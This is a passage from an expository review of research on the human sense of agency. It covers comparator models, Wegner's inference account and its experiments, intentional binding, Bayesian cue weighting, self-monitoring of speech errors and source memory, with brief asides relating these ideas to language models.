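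That answers the objection that feedback played no part, but it doesn't explain why a mismatch left agency intact. If predicted and actual feedback had to be identical, a tilt of 10 degrees should have been enough to abolish the sense of agency. The obvious fix is to add a threshold, so that only larger mismatches affect agency. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* describes a version in which small errors lead only to corrections, while large ones also reach awareness and affect agency. There is good evidence that correction comes before awareness. When a target jumped unexpectedly in a 1991 experiment, people became aware of the jump more than 200 milliseconds after their hand had begun to adjust. But a threshold that researchers set after seeing the results explains rather little, and Blakemore and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew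 where it lay. They also noted that people can miss fairly large deviations as long as they achieve what they wanted, so the threshold may not be a fixed number of degrees.

Recordings of brain activity give some independent support for separating these processes. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) describes an experiment in which people's movements produced a sound after a delay. One brain response was linked to short delays, around the point where people begin to notice them, and another was linked to longer delays, conscious detection and a weaker feeling of having caused the sound. The brain can apparently register that feedback is late while the person still feels they caused it.

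### Agency without feedback

If the sense of agency requires a match with actual feedback, people without feedback should lack it. Two patients, I.W. and G.L., lost their sense of touch and of limb position over most of their bodies after viral infections. Both can still move, and both say they control their movements. Some psychologists have taken this as proof that feedback is unnecessary.

However, both patients can see their limbs, and *Commentary on Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen* argues that G.L.'s case may even favour the model. When she watched a video of herself gesturing as she talked, she said she had not felt in control of the gestures. I.W. once told a story with his hands hidden behind a screen, and made 14 identifiable gestures in 20 seconds before announcing that he was starting to use his hands. These are anecdotes, and healthy people also gesture without paying much attention.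 Carruthers agrees that a proper test would have to compare the patients with healthy controls.

Phantom limbs are harder for the model to explain. Some amputees feel that they can wiggle the fingers of a missing hand, which cannot send any feedback. Carruthers suggests that the brain mistakes other signals for feedback from the hand. When an examiner touched the cheek of one such patient, the patient also felt the touch on his missing thumb, probably because neighbouring areas of the cortex deal with the face and the hand. Blakemore and colleagues instead propose that commands to the missing hand still produce predictions, and that people normally experience the predicted position of a limb more than the actual one. Over time the forward model learns that nothing moves, and many patients find that their phantom freezes. This explains the freezing better than false feedback does. But if prediction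 alone can make a phantom feel as though it is moving at will, the sense of agency does not require a match between predicted and actual feedback.

Shaun Gallagher raised a related objection based on timing. People report that they began to move about 80 milliseconds earlier than they did, so their sense of agency seems to arrive before any feedback could. Carruthers replies that people give these reports afterwards and may be remembering the sense of agency as earlier than it was. We can't tell from the reports alone whether they are.

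### Can a comparator explain inserted thoughts?

Frith wanted the same mechanism to explain both alien movements and alien thoughts. The philosopher John Campbell developed this proposal in 1999 by treating thinking as a kind of motor process. The brain would issue something like a command to think, keep a copy, and compare the copy with the thought that followed. A thought without a matching copy would seem to come from someone else.

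The parts of the comparator model are hard to match to parts of thinking. A reach produces feedback through the eyes and skin, but a thought has no obvious equivalent. Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen objected in 2007 that thoughts are not motor processes, so the comparator model does not apply to them. Gallagher asked what an intention to think could be. If people had to form a conscious intention before each thought, that intention would be another thought and would need an intention of its own. Campbell can escape this regress by treating the command as unconscious, as most motor commands are. But then ordinary unbidden thoughts are a problem, since people don't attribute them to anyone else.

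A broken comparator should also make a patient's thoughts and movements feel alien quite generally, but patients usually complain only about particular ones. Synofzik and colleagues observe that delusions of control rarely concern trivial actions and tend to involve ones with strong emotional or moral significance. A comparator that works only on motor signals can't explain this pattern, because those signals don't carry information about an action's emotional or moral significance.

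One way to defend the model is to limit it to inner speech. People often think in words, and talking silently to oneself may involve some of the same motor planning as talking aloud. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* examines how motor prediction could contribute to agency over inner speech. This is a plausible approach to hearing voices, but it would not cover inserted thoughts that the patient doesn't experience as speech. *Fractured Phenomenologies* instead distinguishes two ways to understand comparators and favours a "filter model", which centres on cancelling sensory feedback.

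Lukitsch reports in *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* that explaining the sense of agency in thought and action the same way has lost support, because the two place different constraints on the experience of agency and on conscious prediction. That seems right about people, but a lack of feedback is less of an obstacle for a language model, since each word it samples comes back to it as input.

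### Whether a match is necessary or sufficient

Some of the best support for the model comes from experiments in which people caused a sound. Atsushi Sato and Asako Yasuda (2005) taught people that each of two buttons produced its own tone, then asked them to rate from 0 to 100 the extent to which they had produced the tone they heard. Ratings were at the top of the scale when the expected tone came on time. They fell when the tone was late or wrong, even though people had pressed the button the same way.

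In a second experiment, the computer sometimes played the tone by itself, at the person's average reaction time. When people pressed the button at about that moment, they tended to say they had caused the tone. The match gave them a sense of agency over a tone they had not caused, as the comparator model predicts.

Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, found no illusory sense of agency in experiments that they believed should have produced one if the comparator model were correct. People can be unsure whether they caused a noise but certain that they moved, so the results may conflict partly because Sato and Yasuda asked about a tone, while Christensen and Grunbaum were interested in the movement itself.

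There is also evidence that a match is not necessary. In a "helping hands" experiment, people kept their arms still while another person's hands moved where their own would normally appear. If they heard an instruction before each movement, they felt some agency over it. Synofzik and colleagues argue that people who are not moving issue no motor command, so there is no copy of one from which to predict the movement in detail. Defenders of the model can say that the prediction came from the spoken instruction instead, but the model's link to movement control depends on predictions from motor commands.

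Synofzik and colleagues also argue that a comparator is not sufficient to explain the sense of agency. They cite evidence that the pleasantness of an outcome can change how people perceive the action that led to it, even though this information arrives after the action. They add that no comparator output could amount to a judgement of agency, since a judgement also draws on beliefs and circumstances. Bayne and Pacherie (2007), in *Narrators and comparators*, accept that comparators explain the experience of acting, while a person's story about themselves helps to explain their judgements. This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves the model explaining much less than it was originally meant to, because most of the experiments measure agency by asking people and so are largely about judgements.

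Hila (2025), in *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction*, takes the middle position that comparator feedback is necessary but not sufficient for the sense of agency. He also points out that people feel agency over projects that last for years, while a comparator deals with brief movements.

Carruthers thinks the comparator model's main weakness is that it needs constant adjustment. To explain why patients with parietal damage still feel agency, he proposes that a visual match can make up for missing feedback from the limb. But in Sato and Yasuda's experiment, the sight of the finger on the button matched the prediction perfectly, and a wrong tone still reduced the sense of agency. Nothing in the model determines which sense should take priority. Synofzik and colleagues propose that the brain weighs several cues by their reliability, and that the comparison is only one of them.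 Carruthers agrees that this fits the difficult cases more naturally, but he doubts that any result could count against it, so he still considers the comparator model better supported.

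## Inferring authorship after the act

The comparator model relies on motor commands that people are mostly unaware of. The American psychologist Daniel Wegner began with something people do notice: they think of doing a thing and then see it happen. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley proposed that people feel they have willed an act when they interpret their own thought as its cause. Nahmias (2005) explains that the idea borrows from David Hume's account of causation. When one billiard ball moves after another strikes it, we infer that the first strike caused the movement, but we never see the causation itself. On Wegner's view, we learn about our own will in the same way.

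### Three conditions for feeling that one did it

Wegner and Wheatley ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain branch is about to move. It moves. If this kept happening, you would start to feel that you were moving the branch. You wouldn't feel this if the branch had moved before you thought of it, if something else had moved instead, or if you noticed a lumberjack at work on the tree. Each exception corresponds to a condition:

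- **Priority.** The thought comes shortly before the act. Wegner and Wheatley guess that the longest workable gap is somewhere between 3 and 30 seconds, based on how long a thought stays in mind without effort.
- **Consistency.** The thought fits the act. A dowser's forked stick flips after tiny wrist movements whose effect is hard to foresee, so the dowser can't recall a thought that matches and concludes that the stick moved by itself.
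- **Exclusivity.** No other cause is evident.

People can disown their own acts when the third condition fails. In experiments by Wegner and Fuller, students rested their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, with another person's fingers on top. They had to sense from the other person's muscles which answer that person favoured, then press that key. The other person was working with the experimenters and never heard the questions. The students still got 87 per cent of the easy questions right, so the knowledge must have been theirs, but they gave the other person 37 per cent of the credit for the answers.

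The opposite error occurs when a rival cause is hidden. Toida discusses magicians' forcing, in which a performer steers a spectator towards a particular card, but the spectator may still feel they chose freely.

This theory needs no signal from the motor system. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a review of the field, describes the proposed mechanism as a general-purpose one that works from what a person observes. The person's only advantage over a bystander is knowing what they were just thinking. A system without muscles could make the same inference if it kept some record of its earlier "thoughts".

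### The "I Spy" experiment

To test the priority condition, Wegner and Wheatley needed acts that people had not performed but might believe they had. Each of 51 students sat across a small table from a confederate who posed as another student. Both rested their fingertips on a board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a photograph of about fifty small toys. After about thirty seconds, music played in the student's headphones as a cue to stop the cursor. The student then marked a point on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

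The student also heard a word on each trial, supposedly as a distraction, and believed that the confederate was hearing different words. The confederate was actually hearing instructions, which on four trials were to steer the cursor to a particular toy, such as a swan, and stop there at the end of a countdown. Each of these trials used a different toy, and the student heard its name at a different time, either 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. On the remaining trials, the confederate let the student make the stop.

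Students gave the forced stops an average score of 52. The score was higher when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after (p < 0.05). Stops that students had made freely scored 56, about the same as forced stops with a well-timed word. (Lindsey's experiments on language models include a counterpart, which plants the thought by altering the network's activations.)

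Hearing the word might have made students push the cursor towards the toy, in which case their claim would have been partly true. Wegner and Wheatley checked this on the free trials. After hearing the name of a toy in the picture, students stopped 7.60 centimetres from it on average, compared with 7.83 when the word named something that wasn't there. The difference was not significant, so the words probably did not influence their movements.

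The data are limited, however. The confederate often failed to force the stop in time, which left only 27 to 40 usable ratings for each timing, and only eight students supplied ratings for all four timings. Many students also said afterwards that they had searched the picture for the toy they heard named. Someone who is looking for the swan when the cursor lands on it has a reason to report an intention, whether or not they felt they had moved the board. Wegner and Wheatley concede that they don't know which aspect of having the toy in mind produced the effect.

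Another weakness is that neither end of the rating scale meant "the other person did this". Students gave themselves only 56 out of 100 even for stops that nobody had forced. The experiment shows that a well-timed thought can make people claim more strongly that they intended something, but it doesn't show that they mistook the confederate's act for wholly their own.

### Other people's arms

The rival cause was much more obvious in the "helping hands" experiments, because the moving hands belonged to someone else. In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman had a helper reach through the sleeves of a smock that hid the participant's own arms. The helper followed recorded instructions such as "give the OK sign with both hands", which some participants also heard. Afterwards, all participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled the arms and willed them to move.

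In the first experiment, with 33 participants, the average rating was 3.00 among those who heard the instructions and 2.05 among those who heard nothing. The second experiment, with 137 participants, added a group who heard instructions that did not match the movements. The averages were 2.46 for matching instructions, 1.77 for mismatched instructions and 1.74 for silence, so instructions raised the ratings clearly only when they matched the movements. Participants who heard matching instructions felt a little more control than they otherwise would have, but all the averages were below the middle of the scale, and participants were far from convinced that the arms were obeying them.

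The third experiment varied the timing and also had some participants move their own hands:

| What participants heard and did | Average rating of control |
|---|---|
| No instructions | 1.82 |
| Instructions 3 seconds late | 1.71 |
| Instructions at the same time as the helper | 2.02 |
| Instructions 3 seconds early | 2.55 |
| Same time, while making small copies of the movements | 2.87 |
| Same time, while tapping their legs | 2.32 |

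Late instructions did not raise people's ratings of control, as the priority condition predicts. The ratings for copying and tapping help show whether people had been making tiny movements under the smock, which would have given a comparator motor commands to compare with what they saw. Copying raised the ratings, but people who tapped their legs still rated their control somewhat higher than people who had no useful warning (p = 0.06). A matching motor command seems to strengthen the feeling of control without being necessary for it.

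The table also shows that hearing the instructions at the same time as the helper, the main condition in the first two experiments, raised ratings by only 0.2 points over silence here. Individual ratings typically varied by about a point around the average. Wegner and colleagues found a clear effect when they pooled all four groups who heard the instructions in time. The effect probably exists, but it is small and may depend on how early people hear the instructions.

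People might give the ratings they think an experimenter wants, so the second experiment also measured sweating through skin conductance. The helper snapped a rubber band against one wrist before and after the session. Everyone responded to the first snap, but only people who had heard matching instructions responded as strongly to the second. Wegner and colleagues suggest that these people had come to empathize with the arms. That is possible, but the strength of the response was almost uncorrelated with how much control people reported (r = 0.05), so the response is weak evidence that they felt agency.

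Wegner's theory also offers an alternative to Carruthers' explanation of why some patients mistook an experimenter's well-performed gesture for their own. Wegner and colleagues point out that the patients were thinking of the correct gesture before they saw it, which satisfies priority and consistency.

### Does a false feeling of will show that will does nothing?

Wegner and Wheatley draw a much larger conclusion from these results. They argue that unconscious processes cause both the thought and the act, and that people are wrong to believe their conscious thoughts cause their actions. They compare this to the statistical problem of two things being correlated only because a third causes both. They also cite Benjamin Libet's experiments from the 1980s, in which a slow change in brain activity began at least 550 milliseconds before people moved a finger. People reported becoming aware of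 the intention to move only 350 to 400 milliseconds after that change began.

According to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, people take experiments like "I Spy" to threaten free will largely because they suggest that the experience of acting is sometimes illusory. But occasional illusions aren't enough to support Wegner's conclusion. A driver who finds her fuel gauge stuck at "full" has no reason to conclude that fuel plays no role in moving the car. In "I Spy", the student's thought didn't cause the stop because the experimenters had arranged for someone else to cause it. We can't infer from this what caused the stops on the other trials, or what causes a person to pick up a cup at home.

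Showing that intentions don't cause actions would require evidence that people would act the same way if their intentions were different. Libet's timings don't provide that, since an intention could be a later link in a causal chain that begins with unconscious activity. Wegner and Wheatley themselves accept that the apparent cause and the real one probably coincide some of the time. Other critics doubt that the students experienced their thoughts as causing anything. The students may have felt only that their hand was contributing to a joint movement, which would have been a reasonable belief.

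These objections do not refute the more modest claim. In Wegner's later summary of the theory, the feeling of having willed an act indicates that a person thinks they caused it, but does not show how the act came about. This can be true even if intentions do cause actions.

### A key press and a tone that seem closer together

Ratings of control depend on how people understand the question. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) instead tested whether agency affects when events seem to happen. Nine people watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds and reported where it was when an event occurred. First they judged each event alone, such as a key press or a tone. Then the key press set off a tone 250 milliseconds later, and they judged when one or the other occurred.

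For comparison, the experimenters used magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex to make a person's hand twitch. In a third condition, they aimed the pulse at another part of the head, where it produced only a click. The same tone followed the twitch and the click. The table gives the change in each event's judged time relative to the same event on its own.

| First event | Change in its judged time | Change in the judged time of the tone |
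|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later |
| Click only | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier |

The perceived times of the key press and the tone shifted towards each other, which shortened the apparent interval by 61 milliseconds. The perceived times of the twitch and the tone shifted apart by 58 milliseconds. Haggard and his co-authors called the first effect intentional binding and suggested that a specific brain mechanism ties intentional acts to their results.

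In a second experiment, twelve people pressed a key that produced a tone after 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block of trials, the tone seemed to come 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds early, respectively. When the delays came in random order, the shift for the 250-millisecond delay dropped to 32 milliseconds, and the tone seemed slightly late at the longer delays. Binding therefore depends on the effect coming soon and at a predictable time.

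### Intention or causation?

Psychologists adopted binding as an indirect measure of agency because participants don't have to say who did what. But a magnetically induced twitch doesn't only lack the intention behind a key press. It is also surprising and a less natural cause of a tone. When researchers move a person's finger mechanically, they generally still find binding, though less of it. People may bind any two events they take to be cause and effect. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) describes this alternative, causal binding, as joining sensory data in space and time when they seem to have a common cause.

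Marc Buehner tested the idea in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012). According to PsyPost's *causation warps our perception of time*, participants predicted when a flash would occur. One group caused the flash by their own action, a second group saw a machine cause it, and a third served as a baseline. Both causal groups expected the flash earlier than the baseline group did, and they did not differ reliably from each other. Buehner concluded that binding does not require intention.

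In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and colleagues used virtual reality to match what people saw and felt. People pressed a virtual button themselves, watched a replay of a virtual hand pressing it, or watched the button go down alone. They then estimated the delay before a tone. Their estimates were equally short whether they pressed the button or watched the hand press it, and longer when the button moved alone. Yet people reported more agency when they had pressed the button themselves, so binding should also have differed between those two conditions if it measured agency.

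That result has not held up well. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the study in three experiments with 26 people each. The third followed the original closely, using recordings of each person's own hand for the replays. In that experiment, people estimated the interval at 378 milliseconds on average when they had pressed the button, 410 when they had watched the hand and 411 when the button had moved alone. Pressing gave the shortest estimates in the other two experiments as well. Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that the estimates of Suzuki's participants were drifting towards an average, but their comparison didn't support this. They tentatively attribute the original result to less precise hand tracking.

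Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that binding depends on intention rather than causation, which goes beyond their data. The button's movement caused the tone in all three conditions, so they could not have detected a contribution from causation. They also can't separate the effect of intention from that of predictable timing, because a person who presses a button knows more precisely when it will go down than a person who watches. The second experiment by Haggard and his co-authors had already shown that predictability matters.

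Most plausibly, believing in a causal link produces some binding, and acting oneself often adds more, for unclear reasons. If so, binding alone is a poor measure of agency. Toida cites a study in which giving people a choice of action changed their explicit ratings of agency but not binding. Individual results are also erratic. Saad, Musolino and Hemmer (2020), in *Intentional binding*, examined two datasets whose group averages were as expected. In one, 15 of 35 people had an average shift in the wrong direction for either the act or its outcome, as did 11 of 20 in the other.

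### Weighing several cues at once

Wegner's theory does not easily explain the findings that best fit the comparator model. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a review of agency in ageing, notes that inference after the fact can hardly replace prediction in explaining why self-produced sensations feel weaker. By 2004 Wegner and colleagues treated prior thought as one of many indicators of authorship, along with posture, bodily feedback, predictions from motor commands, what people see, other people's orders and the consequences of the act.

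Matthis Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen developed an account of this kind in 2008, and James Moore and Paul Fletcher reviewed the approach in 2012. In *Schizotypy and the vicarious experience of agency* (2020), Moore, Tang and Cioffi describe a growing consensus that motor control signals and situational cues both contribute to the sense of agency. They suggest that unusual experiences of agency arise when some cues have more influence than usual.

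A standard way to combine cues is to weight each by its reliability, defined as one divided by the variance of its errors. Suppose someone's sight of their hand has a typical error of 2 degrees and their bodily sense of it has a typical error of 6. The reliabilities are 1/4 and 1/36, so vision gets 90 per cent of the weight. If the hand looks as if it veered 10 degrees to the right but feels as if it went straight, the combined estimate is 9 degrees to the right. In dim light, where vision might also have a typical error of 6 degrees, the estimate would be 5.

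This gives an estimate of where the hand went, but not of who moved it. For that, one can use Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis according to how well it predicts the evidence. Imagine a person drawing a line on a screen, where a computer sometimes takes over the cursor. All the figures here are invented:

- Before looking, the person gives a probability of 0.9 to "I am moving the cursor".
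- When they are moving it, the cursor departs from the predicted direction by an error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 degrees.
- When the computer is moving it, every direction within a range of 180 degrees is equally likely.

The probability of "self" after seeing a deviation of *d* degrees is

P(self | *d*) = 0.9 × N(*d*) / [0.9 × N(*d*) + 0.1 × 1/180]

where N(*d*) is the height of the normal curve at *d*. At 10 degrees the curve has a height of 0.0108, and 1/180 is 0.0056. The top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.0108 = 0.00972, and the bottom adds 0.1 × 0.0056 = 0.00056 to that. The result is about 0.95. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for someone who starts out undecided.

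| Deviation | P(self), starting from 0.9 | P(self), starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 15 degrees | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 20 degrees | 0.04 | 0.005 |

The strict comparator model could not explain why people correct a tilt of 10 degrees and still feel that they are drawing. If people instead infer authorship by comparing hypotheses, a 10-degree deviation is large for their own error, but the alternative explains it so poorly, and was so unlikely to begin with, that "self" remains the better hypothesis. At 20 degrees, "self" has almost no support. The calculation therefore produces a threshold without a separate rule.

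The starting probability corresponds to Wegner's exclusivity condition. When someone else also has a hand on the mouse, "self" starts with a lower probability, so a smaller deviation is enough to make it the less likely explanation. More noise has the opposite effect. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees instead of 5, a person who started at 0.9 would still give "self" a probability of 0.90 after a deviation of 20 degrees. The patients with schizophrenia who accepted an experimenter's hand as their own are a similar case if their predictions are indeed imprecise, though this doesn't explain why some of them also disown movements they have made.

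Carruthers' complaint that no result could count against such an account is partly justified, because a theorist who is free to choose the starting probability and the noise can fit almost any result. Experimenters can address this by fixing both in advance. They can measure a person's ordinary drawing error on trials without interference and vary how often the computer takes over. The model then makes a definite prediction about where that person will stop claiming the line as their own. Toida describes a similar model of binding, which infers whether an act and an outcome share a cause and adjusts their apparent timing to fit. It accounts for the time estimates of several people, but not everyone seems to follow the same strategy.

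### Claiming the good outcomes

People are more likely to see themselves as the cause of an outcome when it is a success. In a 1975 study by Ellen Langer and Jane Roth, people who correctly predicted many of the first results of a chance event tended to believe they had some control over it. Toida cites experiments in which feedback about success or failure changed how much agency people reported over nearly identical actions. Toida also cites experiments from 2026 in which failing to reach a goal substantially reduced reported agency.

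Vanity is the obvious explanation for why people take more credit for successes than failures, but Wegner and Wheatley offer another. People who attempt something usually picture themselves succeeding, so success matches their earlier thought better than failure does. Wegner and Wheatley cite evidence that depressed people, who think of success less often, are less likely to overestimate their control over good outcomes. Vanity could also explain this if depressed people are less vain. A study by Emily Pronin and Wegner separates the two explanations better. People whom the experimenters had led to think ill of someone were more likely to claim responsibility for harming that person, although vanity should have made them deny it.

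Taking success as a sign of one's own agency can also be sound reasoning. Suppose a player hits a target 80 per cent of the time when she controls the cursor, the computer hits it 20 per cent of the time when it does, and each is equally likely to be in control. By Bayes' rule, a hit should raise her probability of having been in control from 0.5 to 0.8, and a miss should lower it to 0.2. If the computer is as accurate as she is, a hit is no evidence of who was in control, and any remaining tendency to claim the hits is a bias. Experiments therefore need to control how well the alternative cause performs and what participants believe about it.

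These results don't necessarily conflict with the case of the typist, who hits the wrong key and never doubts that she pressed it, because she could still say that she had little control over what appeared on the screen. An experimenter who asks only "How much control did you have?" can't tell whether failure made people doubt that they had acted or only that they had acted well.

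## Recognising one's own speech and remembering who said what

A speaker who says "left" when she means "right" often stops and corrects herself. She has noticed that the word was wrong, but she doesn't suspect that someone else said it. Catching an error and recognising one's own words are separate abilities, though they may draw on the same information. Speech is the human action most like what a language model does, because a speaker produces a string of words and hears each one.

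### How speakers catch their own slips

Levelt's *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (1983) analysed 959 occasions on which Dutch speakers corrected or interrupted themselves while describing patterns of coloured dots. A typical example is "Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black". Levelt considered two explanations of how people notice such errors. Speakers might have direct access to the processes that choose words and build sentences, and check each stage as it runs. Or they might have access only to the result, and check it by listening to it as they would to anyone else's speech.

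Levelt preferred the second explanation, partly because people need a comprehension system anyway. In his account, a speaker forms a message, then chooses words and turns them into a plan for pronouncing them, which he equates with inner speech. The comprehension system can interpret this plan before the speaker says it (the inner loop) and the audible words afterwards (the outer loop). A monitor compares the interpreted meaning with the intended message and signals an error if they differ enough. This resembles the comparison of desired and actual states in the comparator model. The monitor can detect a wrong word but can't identify who said it.

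The monitor misses many errors. Levelt's speakers used the wrong colour name 472 times and corrected 218 of these errors (46 per cent). They corrected about 57 per cent of errors at the end of a phrase but only about 15 per cent of those furthest from the end. Levelt attributes this difference to attention rising as a phrase finishes. Speakers may have noticed some errors without bothering to correct them.

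Timing gives the best evidence that people check their words before hearing them. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) gives an estimate of 350 to 400 milliseconds for hearing a word, recognizing it and stopping speech. Yet many interruptions come only about 140 milliseconds after the error begins. Someone who says "v– horizontal" has stopped too soon to be reacting to the sound of "vertical". People also report slips when they recite tongue-twisters silently.

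Hearing still helps people catch some errors. In one experiment, when loud noise masked their voices, people caught 84 per cent of errors in where the mouth forms a consonant, compared with 92 per cent without the noise. Presumably they could feel the movement. But they caught only 19 per cent of voicing errors, such as saying "b" for "p", down from 72 per cent.

Nozari, Dell and Schwartz (2011), in *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?*, proposed that the inner check does not involve comprehension. When a person names a picture of a cat, related words such as "dog" also become active. Usually one word is much more active than the others, but when the speaker makes an error, several tend to be highly active at once. A monitor could measure this conflict without understanding any of the words. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that in simulations, a monitor with a suitable threshold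 caught about half the errors and raised a false alarm on fewer than 1 per cent of correct words.

If speakers rely on comprehension to find their errors, people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, should miss more errors when they understand speech poorly. Nozari's dissertation of the same title (2011) reports that patients' ability to detect errors correlated strongly with how well they produced words, but not significantly with how well they understood them. Gauvin and Hartsuiker also describe a woman who had lost nearly all ability to understand speech. She still tried to correct many of her errors in speech sounds but ignored her errors of meaning.

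This evidence counts against a monitor that works only through comprehension, but it is weaker than it looks. When Roelofs reanalysed data from another group of patients, he found that their skills in producing and perceiving speech sounds were correlated after all. *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, a defence of the comprehension account, adds that Nozari and colleagues accept that people monitor their audible speech by understanding it. Their account therefore needs two mechanisms, while Levelt's needs only one. The conflict account also doesn't explain how speakers repair the errors they detect.

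Conflict inside the production system reflects how close the competition between words was. Only the speaker would have this information, but it would not be enough for her to recognize her own words. If somebody changed a word after she had chosen it, the conflict would be the same, and she would have to notice the change some other way.

### Saying "grey" and hearing "green"

*Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which people said one word and heard themselves say another. 78 Swedish speakers took a Stroop test, in which people see colour names in coloured letters and have to name the colour of the letters instead of reading the word. Participants heard themselves through a headset that muffled the direct sound of their voices. On early trials, an experimenter in a hidden room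 recorded them saying "grey" and "green". On four of the 250 trials, when the participant said one of these words, the software blocked it and played the recording of the other.

The two Swedish words, *grå* and *grön*, start alike. The inserted word was also always the one printed on the screen, so it sounded like an ordinary mistake in the test. Immediately after the exchange, the question "What did you say?" appeared on the screen. It also followed four trials without an exchange, and in those trials people almost always repeated what they had said.

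The experimenters interviewed participants at the end, asking increasingly direct questions. They counted an exchange as detected even if the participant was only vaguely confused, or first mentioned noticing something after learning about the trick. Even by this generous standard, participants detected only 32 per cent of the 92 exchanges in which the recording lined up closely with the spoken word, and very few could say with certainty what had happened. Participants detected exchanges with worse timing nearly twice as often.

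Participants failed to detect 91 exchanges in all:

| What the participant did after saying "grey" and hearing "green" | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Answered "green" | 35 |
| Corrected themselves unprompted, as in "I mean grey" | 15 |
| Answered "grey", but later explained that they had been correcting a mistake | 27 |
| Answered "grey", with no clear sign of what they believed | 14 |

Lind and colleagues conclude from the first three rows that people accepted the inserted word as their own in 85 per cent of undetected exchanges. The third row is the weakest evidence, because it relies on what people said in the interview about an answer that was correct when they gave it. Across all 92 well-timed exchanges, including those that people detected, participants accepted the inserted word in 57 (62 per cent) and gave it as their answer in 26 (28 per cent).

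These numbers are still striking because participants could feel their mouths forming the other word and hear some of it through their skulls. Lind and colleagues argue that speakers often have only a rough idea of what they are about to say and learn what they meant partly by listening. *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* calls this the "self-comprehension" hypothesis.

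The data don't require such a large claim. People who said "I mean grey" knew which word they had intended. They compared it with what they heard, found a mismatch, and took it for a slip of the tongue, which is how Levelt's outer loop should work. Those who answered "green" may have been admitting the same supposed slip. Participants attributed the error to the wrong source, which is understandable, since they made real mistakes on about 2 per cent of trials and few people would suspect a headset of changing their words. In a calculation like the one for the line on the screen, "my tongue slipped" would have a far higher prior probability than "someone replaced my voice". The experiment is therefore a problem for any theory in which a mismatch between predicted and heard speech is enough to make a word feel foreign.

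### How many people noticed?

In *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) try to answer three objections from Meekings and colleagues. One objection concerns the detection rate. Once a participant had detected an exchange, Lind and colleagues dropped that person's remaining trials, 129 in total across participants, because anyone who knows about the trick will listen for it. Meekings and colleagues included these trials and calculated a detection rate of 73 per cent.

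That figure seems too high. It comes from the published counts if one treats all 129 dropped trials as detected, along with the 14 in the last row of the table. But dropping the trials also biases the result, because a person who never noticed anything contributed up to four exchanges, while someone who noticed the first contributed only one. Counting only the first exchange each person heard avoids both problems. Lind and colleagues report that people detected 38 per cent of these, although half of them were mistimed.

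Neither side stresses how many participants detected at least one exchange. The analysis counted no more than one detection per person, so its 64 detections came from 64 of the 78 participants. People usually missed a given exchange the first time, but by the end of the session most had at least a vague suspicion about one.

Another objection is that a recording played through headphones doesn't sound the way speakers hear their own voice from inside, so any voice might have had the same effect. Lind and colleagues accept this possibility, and think speakers will work out what they have said from any voice that is plausible enough in the context. *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own* gives some support for this. It reports that people who heard a stranger say the same words in time with their own speech could come to perceive the voice as theirs. But the illusion is fragile.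 In *Rubber voice illusion exposed neural correlates of voice perception and vocal adaptation*, about half the participants reported some sense of ownership or agency over a well-matched voice, but the average rating was close to neutral.

Meekings and colleagues also suspect that the Stroop test was to blame for the missed exchanges, because suppressing the printed word leaves people less able to monitor their speech. Gauvin and Hartsuiker agree that this could be the explanation and don't regard the experiment as conclusive evidence against Levelt's loops. Lind and colleagues reply that the test makes monitoring unusually easy, because people have just seen the right answer and a long run of correct answers has taught them that they rarely go wrong. In conversation, they argue, people have no such standard to check against.

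Both sides have a point, but participants had also read the inserted word a moment before they heard it, so it matched something already in their minds, as Wegner's conditions of priority and consistency require. Lind and colleagues themselves expect that someone who names a picture of a cat and hears "mat" would distrust the word. Their result applies to substitutions the speaker could easily have made by mistake, and it is unclear how often people would accept one in ordinary conversation.

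### Remembering who said what

Participants in the speech-exchange experiment had to say within moments whose word it was. People more often face such questions later, when they try to recall which of two friends suggested a restaurant, or whether they replied to a message or only meant to.

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that people infer where a memory came from by its qualities, because the memory itself does not include a record of its origin. They called this process reality monitoring when the choice is between something perceived and something imagined or thought. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of one's own thoughts tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them, such as searching for a word. Someone who vividly remembers a friend's tone of voice will therefore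 tend to attribute the remark to the friend, while someone who remembers struggling to phrase it will tend to attribute it to themselves.

Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended this account in 1993 to source monitoring in general, which includes remembering which of two other people said something, or whether one said something or only thought it. People make many of these judgements quickly, based on how the memory feels. Others involve deliberate reasoning, as when someone decides that a joke can't have been theirs because they hadn't yet heard the news it refers to when it was told.

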